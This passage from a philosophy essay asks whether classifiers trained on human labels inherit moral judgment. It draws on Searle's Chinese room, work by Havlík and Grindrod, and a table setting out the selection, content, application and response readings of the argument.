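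Searle raised an older objection, that a computer program has syntax but no semantics. He imagined himself in a room, following a manual to answer questions written in Chinese. His answers would convince a Chinese speaker, but he wouldn't understand a word. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, replies that even following the manual requires identifying a symbol as a symbol, which he calls a minimal semantic content. This seems too little to give a classifier's output the meaning "narwhal", because a program can identify a number as the brightness of a certain point without identifying a whale. Function-based theories have a better reply, that meaning depends on a system's history and its connections to the world, which Searle's description of the room leaves out.

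Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that earlier attempts to settle whether language models use words meaningfully relied on theories of mental content. But words can be meaningful without expressing a thought. A parrot that has learned to say "narwhal" produces an English word, and a label on a screen is at least as clearly an English word. So a critic who denies that the classifier has any states about narwhals can still accept that its output means *narwhal* in English.

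### Where the argument fails

The inheritance argument fails in different places depending on what "contain moral judgment" means:

| Reading | Do human concepts contain moral judgment? | Does training pass it on? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Values often explain why people have a concept, but they needn't be moral or part of the concept | The same values help to explain why the classifier has the label |
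| Content | Not *narwhal* or *parking sign*, but plausibly *cruel* | It depends on what gives outputs their meaning |
| Application | Moral views affect how people apply some concepts, such as *intentional* | Training can pass on where annotators drew the line, which depends partly on what their task was |
| Response | Perhaps recognition always involves some slight feeling, but a feeling isn't a moral judgment | Training can pass on information that predicts feelings, but there is no evidence that it passes on feelings |

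On the selection reading, the argument can be sound, but its conclusion is only that people's values help explain which labels the classifier has. On the application reading, annotators can pass on the results of their moral judgments. If they hesitate to call a dog large when the dog could lose its home as a result, a program trained on their answers may also label fewer dogs large. The program would have learned the pattern their leniency produced without being lenient itself.

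On the content reading, the first premise is false as a claim about every concept, so the argument fails for *narwhal* and *parking sign* before anyone has to settle what the outputs mean. An opponent could restrict the argument to words like *cruel*, where the first premise is plausible. The different theories of meaning then matter:

- If outputs have only derived content, the output "cruel" does evaluate, but the evaluation comes from the people who use the word. The premise that training passes it on is false.
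- If function determines content, training may give the program states that track cruelty. The premise is true of reference at best, and a state that tracks cruelty needn't condemn it.
- If social externalism extends to classifiers, the output may share the whole meaning of the word, including any evaluation. This is the most favourable case for the argument, though the meaning comes from the program's connection to a community of speakers, and training is only one part of that connection.
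- If Smith is right, the program doesn't judge anything, so it can't make a moral judgment either.

The premise that engineers train classifiers on human categories is also weaker than it first seemed because, strictly speaking, they train them on human labels. The program that identifies narwhals by the ice had correct labels, but it learned from them to recognise ice.
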